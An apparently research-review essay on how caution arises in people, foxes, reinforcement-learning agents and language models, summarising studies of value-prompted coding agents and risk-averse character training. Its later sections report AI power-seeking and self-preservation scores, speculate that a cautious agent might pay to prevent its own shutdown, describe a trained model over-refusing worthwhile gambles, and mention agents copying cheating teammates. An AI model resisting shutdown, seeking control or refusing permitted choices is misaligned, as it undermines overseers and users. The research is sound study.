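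Results from other countries differ. In Poland, Bojanowska, Kaczmarek and colleagues questioned 215 adults nine months before the first lockdown, then two and four weeks into it (*Changes in values and well-being amidst the COVID-19 pandemic in Poland*, 2021). The table shows average scores on a six-point scale.

| Value | Before | Two weeks in | Four weeks in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal security | 4.85 | 4.96 | 4.89 |
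| Societal security | 5.00 | 5.11 | 5.05 |
| Conformity to rules | 4.38 | 4.55 | 4.53 |
| Tradition | 4.22 | 4.20 | 4.22 |

The rise in security was no longer statistically significant after four weeks, while the rise in conformity to rules lasted, perhaps because the new rules stayed in place. Tradition didn't change. Independence of thought, an openness value, also rose, so people weren't simply shifting from openness to conservation on Schwartz's circle. The changes were small, but they suggest that security responds to circumstances in a way tradition doesn't. However, the Australian researchers report that people there also gave more priority to family, cultural and religious traditions.

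*How personal values follow the societal lockdown due to COVID-19* (Potocan and Nedelko, 2023) found the reverse of the Australian pattern among 85 Slovenian business students. Their conservation values fell during lockdown and then returned close to their earlier level. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* (Tobita, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) found no significant change in security, conformity or tradition between 2018 and 2022, but it surveyed different people each time and only 60 in the first survey. It also cites a study of young Finns, who valued security more after the attacks of 11 September 2001 but soon returned to normal. A shock can evidently raise security values for a while, but nobody has reliably measured how quickly the effect fades.

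A correction for missing evidence should shrink with age, because people gather evidence all their lives, but the results of a longer study don't fit this prediction. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020. The importance people placed on conformity hardly changed, while security became more important to them, most of all among Millennials, the youngest generation in the study. The survey didn't measure tradition. They also cite evidence that students come to value conformity and security more when they graduate, even though they are then learning about the adult world.

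One possible answer from the fox model is that learning is worth less to a fox that won't live long enough to use it. If the chance of dying before the next burrow were one in two, the fox should stop at 0.75, when badgers are only one ahead. Older people might likewise become more cautious because they have less time to benefit from a discovery. But the Dutch figures don't fit this well, because values changed most in the youngest generation and hardly at all in the oldest. Young adults find jobs and homes and have children, so they may come to value security more because they have more to lose.

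### Where an agent's new evidence comes from

Engineers can more easily tell whether a learning agent's caution will fade, because they know where its data come from. An agent trained once on a fixed record receives no more evidence, so its caution stays the same for as long as it is in use.

Engineers can retrain the agent on new data, but this may not help if the agent's own cautious policy produced the data. In the earlier slot-machine example, the pessimistic agent gave A an index of 0.55 and B an index of 0.45. Suppose its designers record its choices and retrain it every month. It always chooses A, so the penalty on A shrinks and A's index rises towards 0.60. B still has four trials and an index of 0.45, so A's lead grows from 0.10 towards 0.15 without any new evidence about B. Unlike the fox, which needed some bad luck to get stuck, this agent gets stuck even though B has the best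 average in its record.

A policy with a KL penalty still tries less favoured actions occasionally, which makes it more like the learner in Denrell's later paper. Suppose a policy takes some action 10 per cent of the time, and a few unlucky results make its estimated reward 1 lower than the alternative's. If the penalty weight is 1 and each new policy is the reference for the next, the action's share falls to 3.9 per cent, then 1.5, then 0.6 over three rounds of training. A system that makes millions of choices between rounds would still try the action often enough to discover the mistake, but one that makes only a hundred might not.

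The third possibility is to train an agent pessimistically on a record and then let it continue learning by acting in the world, a stage engineers call online fine-tuning. The agent now receives new evidence constantly, but its performance often drops before it improves. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this drop as catastrophic in some cases.

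Pessimism itself can cause such a drop. Suppose a familiar action is worth 10, but pessimistic training has lowered its estimate to 2. If the agent then tries another action and finds that it is worth 5, it will switch to it and abandon the better one. Cal-QL, a method the same paper describes, guards against this by keeping the cautious estimates above the value of a reference policy. If the reference policy is worth 8, the estimate for the familiar action stays above 8, so the action worth 5 no longer looks better. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead proposes training a second set of value estimates on the record and a little new experience. The agent then uses a mixture of the old and new estimates. The designer schedules the proportions in advance, which sets how fast the old caution fades.

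Designers could also keep the original penalty during fine-tuning. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, tested this among other options in 63 combinations of task, data and training method. In the 32 combinations where the trained policy was clearly better than the recorded behaviour, they compared keeping the penalty with a warm-up, in which the agent drops the penalty but gathers 5,000 steps of new experience before it changes anything. Keeping the penalty reduced the early losses but severely limited later improvement. It beat the warm-up in only five of the 32 cases, and in those five the policy was already close to the best possible.

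In another 23 combinations, the trained policy was clearly worse than the recorded behaviour. In 13 of these, erasing what the agent had learned and retraining it on the same data plus new experience worked better than continuing to train it on that mixture. Cautious training can therefore leave an agent harder to train than one starting from scratch.

How much caution to keep also depends on whether the world has changed. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared policies that differed in how strongly training had steered them away from uncertain situations. After fine-tuning, the most pessimistic policy did best when the task stayed the same, but the most optimistic did best when features such as gravity, friction and the reward changed.

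Their solution is to keep several policies, ranging from optimistic to pessimistic, and let a controller choose among them at every step. The controller adds a bonus for uncertainty, so it explores different degrees of caution. Across 12 datasets, this method averaged 77.3 points on altered tasks, compared with 59.4 for an agent that learned from scratch. On average, the controller's most-used policy accounted for only 42 per cent of steps, which suggests that no single degree of caution suited every situation. The method still didn't remove the early drop in performance.

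### Ways to bring the evidence back

In pessimistic value iteration, the penalty on an option shrinks as evidence about that option accumulates, which is the obvious remedy for excessive caution. But evidence accumulates only if somebody tries the option. In the slot-machine example, B's penalty would shrink if other people's results with B were added to the record.

A mentor, like the one in Cohen and Hutter's design, can show the agent the results of actions it would never choose itself, but only if the mentor is willing to take them. If an old fox is afraid of burrows, a young fox that follows it won't find the rabbits inside them. Traditions have the same problem when the elders people consult have never lived without the custom either.

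Scheduled trials don't depend on anyone's willingness. Suppose the fox that stopped at 0.9 had to dig at every twentieth burrow. It would expect to lose 0.4 on the first of these digs, or 0.02 per burrow. If it lived in the good environment, it would have a three in four chance of finding a rabbit on that first dig, and would then start digging by choice. The schedule would still lower the average payoff across all foxes, because the rule it replaces was already the best available.

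The outcome would be different if somebody could make the trials safer. A fox with a belief of 0.9 has a 70 per cent chance of meeting a badger at the next burrow. If the badger did 0.4 of harm instead of 1, the dig would be worth 0.3 − 0.28, or 0.02, even before counting what the fox would learn. A therapist does something similar by introducing a patient who fears dogs to a calm dog on a lead, and an engineer does so by testing a new policy in a simulator.

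Denrell and March discuss another remedy: learning more slowly or less precisely, so that a few bad results don't make a learner give up. They warn that this also makes learners persist with poor options. If the fox waited until badgers were three ahead, only one fox in 27 would wrongly give up in the good environment, instead of one in nine. But foxes in the bad environment that lived long enough to give up would dig at six burrows on average instead of four, and would lose 0.5 at each.

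## Language-model agents told or trained to be cautious

The foxes and slot-machine agents became cautious through rewards and evidence. Developers can make a language model cautious more directly, by writing caution into its instructions or training it on cautious answers. The model might learn only a narrow rule, such as choosing the smaller bet from a list of gambles, or it might learn something as broad as a human value, which would also affect how it writes code, chooses between sooner and later rewards, and describes itself.

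### Values in a coding agent's instructions

Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave Schwartz's values to an agent that repeatedly improves a program. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in sessions of up to half an hour. Its only memory between sessions was the code and notes it had saved. Each session, it reread a statement of values about 135 words long and had to make the one change that would most advance them.

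The researchers wrote statements for openness, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence. For comparison, they told some agents that they had no inherent values and gave others a statement of similar length about pleasures such as birdsong. The six tasks included packing circles into a square, matching product records and playing a hard version of Tetris. For each statement and task, the researchers did ten runs of 15 sessions, then scored the final program on cases the agent hadn't seen.

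To combine the tasks, the researchers put the scores on a common scale and compared every run under one statement with every run under another. Openness runs beat no-values runs in about 69 per cent of pairings, while conservation runs beat them in only about 37 per cent. Openness runs beat conservation runs in about 79 per cent. The statement about birdsong made no detectable difference overall, so the effects didn't come from the length of the text.

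The gap was widest on ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems. Liang and colleagues used a problem in which a program must draw a boundary around as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. The table gives averages over ten runs, and its last column shows the results for agents that could rewrite their own values.

| Statement | Score | Lines of code | Practice scorings | Score with editable values |
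|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 1,771 | 33 | 557,242 |
| No values | 550,220 | 949 | 31 | 552,375 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 395 | 50 | 536,851 |

On this problem, every openness run beat every conservation run. All the conservation programs kept building the boundary column by column, while all the openness programs switched to more flexible methods. Conservation programs were shorter than no-values programs on all six tasks, though by only one line in product matching. On the two tasks where language models reviewed the code, they rated conservation programs easier to maintain, on average, than openness programs.

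The pattern didn't hold on every task. Agents given conservation values had the second-highest average of the six conditions at finding formulas to fit data, and agents given openness values did slightly worse at the number game 2048 than agents given no values. Values also mattered less when the agent had less freedom. When the researchers fixed the 2048 program's search engine and let the agent adjust only its settings, the spread between the average scores fell from 1.81 to 0.70 standard deviations.

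### Why the low scores say little against caution

Liang and colleagues told the conservation agents that a solved problem is done and that they should "bank it and stop", but told the openness agents that nothing is ever finished. An agent that stops early will usually lose a contest that rewards further improvement, whether or not it is cautious in other ways.

The scores also couldn't measure the benefits of caution. All the agents, whatever their values, had the same safety rules, which confined them to their workspace and forbade anything irreversible. An agent could discard a bold change that failed and lose at most one session's work. On the functional view, caution is worthwhile because some mistakes are permanent, and these tasks didn't allow any permanent mistakes. The researchers point out that a higher score doesn't make a set of values ethically preferable or an agent safe. A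 fairer test would include a task in which a bad change could destroy something, such as a customer database with no backup.

The agents also probably did not hold these values as people do. An openness agent followed its instructions as closely as a conservation agent did, so in Schwartz's terms both behaved like people who value compliance with rules.

When the agents could edit their values, the gap between the openness and conservation agents on ALE-Bench fell from about 60,000 points to about 20,000. The conservation agents improved, but not necessarily because they corrected their caution. The openness agents got worse, which they shouldn't have done if editing only removed mistakes. On a preliminary reading, most of the edited statements had grown to several times their original length and become so specific to the task that they lacked the breadth Schwartz's theory requires of a value.

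### Constant absolute risk aversion

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to be cautious instead of just instructing them to be. They were motivated by a proposal from the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill about AI agents whose goals conflict with those of their developers. Such an agent might gamble on seizing vast resources if it values every extra dollar equally, but if it is risk-averse enough, it should prefer a modest but reliable payment for cooperating.

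The researchers aimed for constant absolute risk aversion, in which the agent maximises the average of

u(x) = −e^(−αx),

where *x* is the change in its wealth and α sets how strongly it dislikes risk. They set α at 0.01 per dollar. A coin flip for $100 or nothing then has an average utility of −(0.5 × e⁻¹ + 0.5), or −0.684. A certain payment has the same utility when e^(−0.01x) = 0.684, which makes *x* about $38. The agent would therefore choose the flip over a certain $37 but not over a certain $39, although the flip pays $50 on average.

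"Constant" means that the agent's choices don't depend on how rich it is. Starting with an extra $1,000 would multiply the utility of every option by the same number, so the agent would still rank them in the same order. A rich person, by contrast, usually worries less than a poor one about losing $100.

The utility also never rises above zero, which limits how much a huge prize can affect the agent's choice. A guaranteed $100 has a utility of −0.37. A gamble with a 60 per cent chance of an unlimited fortune and a 40 per cent chance of nothing has an expected utility of −0.40, so the agent takes the $100.

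Of the three kinds of caution distinguished earlier, this is risk aversion with known odds, not a pessimistic algorithm's distrust of thin evidence.

To train it, the researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They gave this to one copy of a model, the teacher, and trained a second copy to match the teacher's word probabilities without seeing the constitution. Training minimised the KL divergence between the two copies, the same measure used in a KL penalty, but with the cautious teacher as the reference. The 960 training questions were open-ended, such as whether to leave a stable job for a better-paid but less secure one. The researchers tried twelve versions of the constitution on each of four models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family.

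### From menus of gambles to other decisions

The main test had the models choose among gambles with stated odds, some with astronomically large stakes. The researchers had kept this format out of character training. Zhang and colleagues created the test for *Out-of-distribution generalization of risk aversion in language models* (2026). According to Dhoot and colleagues, Zhang's team found that models trained on low-stakes worked examples kept some of their risk aversion when the payoffs were far larger.

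Dhoot and colleagues repeated three of Zhang and colleagues' training methods on their own models and found that this transfer depends heavily on the method. At astronomical stakes, the untrained Gemma-4-31B made the choice the formula recommends only 2.5 per cent of the time. Training on worked examples that included some exact ties raised this to 86.5 per cent, while training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it only to 3.5 per cent.

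They then ran four tests in new formats. One placed the decision within a longer task, another had the model act through a software tool, a third replaced numerical odds with words such as "likely", and the fourth asked the model to divide a budget. The table shows how often each model made the recommended choice. "Character" means the version trained with the constitution that did best on the menus, and "examples" means the best result from the three earlier methods.

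| Model | Menus, untrained | Menus, character | New formats, untrained | New formats, character | New formats, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 86% | 47% | 77% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 91% | 53% | 75% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 54% | 55% | 89% | 57% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 39% | 28% | 95% | 50% |

The character-trained Qwen models did far better in the new formats than on the menus, probably because the new formats left room for the written calculation required by the constitution. The instructions for the menu test were to think briefly and give only the label of an option.

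Training on worked examples, a form of behaviour cloning, sometimes produced only a narrow rule. Qwen3.8-27B trained this way seems to have learned the form of a cautious answer without learning to be cautious. When asked to divide a budget, it gave a very short answer and bet nearly everything in 94 per cent of cases.

Gemma-4-31B had the opposite problem. After character training, it made the recommended choice every time in three of the new formats. But it also put nothing into the gamble in every budget question, and it rejected all 64 gambles in a further test where accepting was correct. The untrained model accepted all 64 when the researchers put the same constitution in its prompt. They had written in the constitution that the agent should accept clearly worthwhile risks, so training extended the caution to more cases than they intended. The three perfect scores didn't reveal this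 because a model that refuses every gamble also scores perfectly when refusing is correct.

The same model's caution was narrow in another way. Its rate of recommended choices rose from 23 to 81 per cent when it was gambling with its own computing time, but hardly changed when human lives or a user's money were at stake. This was partly intended, because the constitution limited caution to the agent's own resources.

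Constitutions that described character ("I am risk-averse") worked better than those that described procedures ("When I face a choice between gambles…") on all four models. With the simplest constitutions, Gemma-4-31B made the recommended choice on the menus 83 per cent of the time after training on a description, but 56 per cent after training on a procedure. By contrast, when Liang and colleagues rewrote their conservation statement as rules or as traits of character, neither version's score differed significantly from the original's.

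### Effects nobody asked for

Dhoot and colleagues also gave the models nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about other dispositions that concern safety researchers. The table shows the percentage of answers counted as expressing each disposition, before training and averaged across the twelve constitutions after training.

| Model | Sooner rewards | Self-preservation | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking |
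|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 25 → 43 | 68 → 78 | 82 → 89 | 71 → 74 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7 → 26 | 79 → 73 | 89 → 89 | 81 → 80 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55 → 68 | 48 → 64 | 83 → 88 | 72 → 70 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33 → 72 | 69 → 74 | 91 → 91 | 79 → 77 |

All four models became more inclined to take a smaller reward now over a larger one later. One possible reason is that an immediate reward is certain. Training the models to seek risk lowered this preference in three of the four, which supports a link with risk.

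But some of the increase came from character training itself. The researchers also trained the models to be a welcoming museum keeper who loves the mineral fluorite, a character with no stated view on risk. This raised the preference for sooner rewards in three models. In Qwen3.8-27B, the increase was about half that from risk-averse training.

The preference for sooner rewards is evidence that trained caution spreads, but not in the direction Schwartz's theory would suggest, because impatience fits poorly with the self-restraint in conformity and tradition.

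Self-preservation changed less consistently. It rose in three models and fell in the larger Gemma, while the museum keeper's character lowered it in all four.

### Security's neighbour on the circle

In Schwartz's circle of values, security is next to power because people can respond to a threat by controlling relationships and resources. Schwartz suggests that knowing which values help to control anxiety makes it easier to predict people's attitudes and behaviour. If security and power were linked in the same way in AI agents, training them to be cautious might also lead them to seek control.

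There is a reason to expect this even in an agent without anxiety. Suppose the agent can buy a device that makes the coin land heads, which guarantees it $100. The risk-averse agent values the flip at $38, so it would pay up to $62 for the device, while a risk-neutral agent values the flip at $50 and would pay up to $50. Risk aversion can therefore make control more valuable to an agent if the control is certain. Risk aversion discourages seizing control when the attempt is itself a gamble, as a rebellion would be, and Thornley and MacAskill's proposal relies on this. A cautious agent might refuse to rebel and still give up a lot for a safe way to protect its budget or prevent its own shutdown.

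The power-seeking and wealth-seeking scores may not measure what their names suggest. Dhoot and colleagues trained one version of each model on a constitution which stated that there is "no such thing as enough" and that vast resources are exciting. On Gemma-4-31B, this lowered the wealth-seeking score from 81 to 27 per cent, while training the model to be the museum keeper raised it to 93 per cent. The power-seeking scores changed in the same unexpected directions. Someone would have to check the scoring before drawing any conclusion about control.

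Even reliable scores wouldn't isolate the effect of risk aversion, because the risk-averse constitution also described the agent as content with what it had. The coding experiment doesn't help either, because Liang and colleagues put the instruction for agents to keep control of their machinery in the self-enhancement statement, not the conservation one. A direct test would offer risk-averse and risk-neutral agents a safe form of control, such as a veto over changes to their budget, at various prices and compare how much they would pay.

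### How models describe their own caution

If caution had become a general disposition, a model's descriptions of itself might reflect it. Dhoot and colleagues asked their models whether they would endorse preferences such as choosing government bonds over shares despite a lower expected return. Both Gemma models gave the risk-averse answer about 51 per cent of the time before training and about 97 per cent of the time after character training.

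Models trained on example choices changed much less. The version of Gemma-4-31B that learned from worked examples with ties made the recommended choice on 89 per cent of the menus, but it gave the risk-averse answer about itself only 53 per cent of the time. A model can evidently choose cautiously without describing itself as cautious. Qwen3.5-9B also chose somewhat more cautiously after most versions of the character training, but on average it described itself as less risk-averse than before.

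Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes earlier evidence that models can identify tendencies they have learned. But he explains that an accurate self-description isn't enough to show self-knowledge, since a model may correctly call itself a language model only because its developers trained it to. He counts a report as grounded if changing the internal state it describes would change the report. In his experiments, he planted concepts in a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best models detected and named the concept only about 20 per cent of the time.

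Nobody has applied this test to the risk-averse models. The Gemma models may have learned to talk like a cautious person without learning anything about their own choices. Human self-reports can have a similar weakness, as in Witte and colleagues' slot-machine experiments.

### A preference for doing nothing

Some models lean towards inaction although nobody set out to make them cautious. People show omission bias when they judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by failing to act. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models for a related tendency, using 218 moral dilemmas with two versions each. In the first version of one dilemma, a friend will put down a badly injured deer if you ask; in the second, the friend will do it unless you object. Someone who wants the deer put down should ask in the first version and not object in the second.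 A model that neither asks nor objects prefers inaction whatever happens to the deer.

Like Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, this method swaps the outcomes to see whether the models' choices change too. The models chose inaction in both versions between 6 and 55 per cent of the time. Within each family, the larger model did so less often, with the rate falling from 49 to 11 per cent in the Llama family. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose action in both versions (23 per cent) more often than inaction in both (6 per cent).

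These rates overstate how common the tendency is, because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas that divide moral theories. On random samples from all their dilemmas, the average fell from about 30 to 17 per cent. The models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

Another problem with counting these answers as caution is that "no" always meant inaction in Lee and colleagues' test. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found that most of the models they tested tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas however the question was worded, whereas people did not. A model with that tendency would appear to prefer inaction in Lee and colleagues' test even if it had no preference about acting. However, Cheung and colleagues also found a stronger omission bias in models than in people, in both invented dilemmas and everyday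 ones adapted from Reddit.

### Human text or a shared problem

Language models are weak evidence for the functional view that a shared problem makes people and algorithms cautious, because the models learn from human writing. A model trained on text about cautious people can predict that they save money, check their work and stick to what they know. If developers then make it act as a cautious person, it may show all these traits together without having faced any danger. The hopping robot described earlier was not trained on text, so its tendency to stick to familiar behaviour can't have come from human writing.

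The coding experiment is especially open to this objection. Liang and colleagues used a language model to draft their value statements from Schwartz's accounts, then edited them. If an agent follows a description of human conservation values and ends up resembling people who hold them, that doesn't show that caution naturally takes this form. In a separate test, a research agent read selected papers about AI and wrote value statements based on them. The statements tended towards conservation, perhaps because combining advice from many papers favours the safest and most common points.

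Dhoot and colleagues' results fit the same explanation. A sentence such as "I am risk-averse" specifies what kind of character the model should be, and the model can fill in the rest from the text it was trained on. That would explain why descriptions of character worked better than procedures, and why character training changed the Gemma models' self-descriptions while training on choices hardly did.

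Text alone may not account for all of a model's biases. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *CogBias* that models may acquire errors of judgement, including status quo bias, from human writing. They distinguish these from habits that arise in later training, such as favouring the first option on a list. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably caused the biases they had found. That would help explain how a model can have a stronger omission bias than the people whose writing it learned from. But the training usually relies on people's judgements about good answers, so the bias could still come from human preferences rather than from a shared problem.

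An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the training text and the tasks independently. Researchers would train small language models from scratch on one of two collections of writing. One would portray cautious characters much as most human writing does. In the other, people who avoid risk would also love unfamiliar music and ignore custom. Half of the models from each collection would then learn tasks in which evidence is scarce and some mistakes are permanent, and the other half similar tasks in which every mistake can be undone. The instructions would never mention caution.

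The researchers would then look for traits that none of the tasks had rewarded, such as avoiding harmless novelties, keeping to a predecessor's routine or giving something up for control. If these traits come from human text, models that learned to avoid permanent mistakes should differ according to which collection they read, and those trained on the altered collection should seek out new music. If the traits come from the problem of avoiding permanent mistakes, these models should develop the same traits whichever collection they read, and models whose mistakes could be undone should not develop them.

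A group of simulated robots with no language would show what behavior the problem can produce without any text. The robots would need companions and predecessors, because a lone agent has nobody to conform to. Researchers would also have to measure copying separately from caution, since coding agents copy their teammates even when they are cheating.
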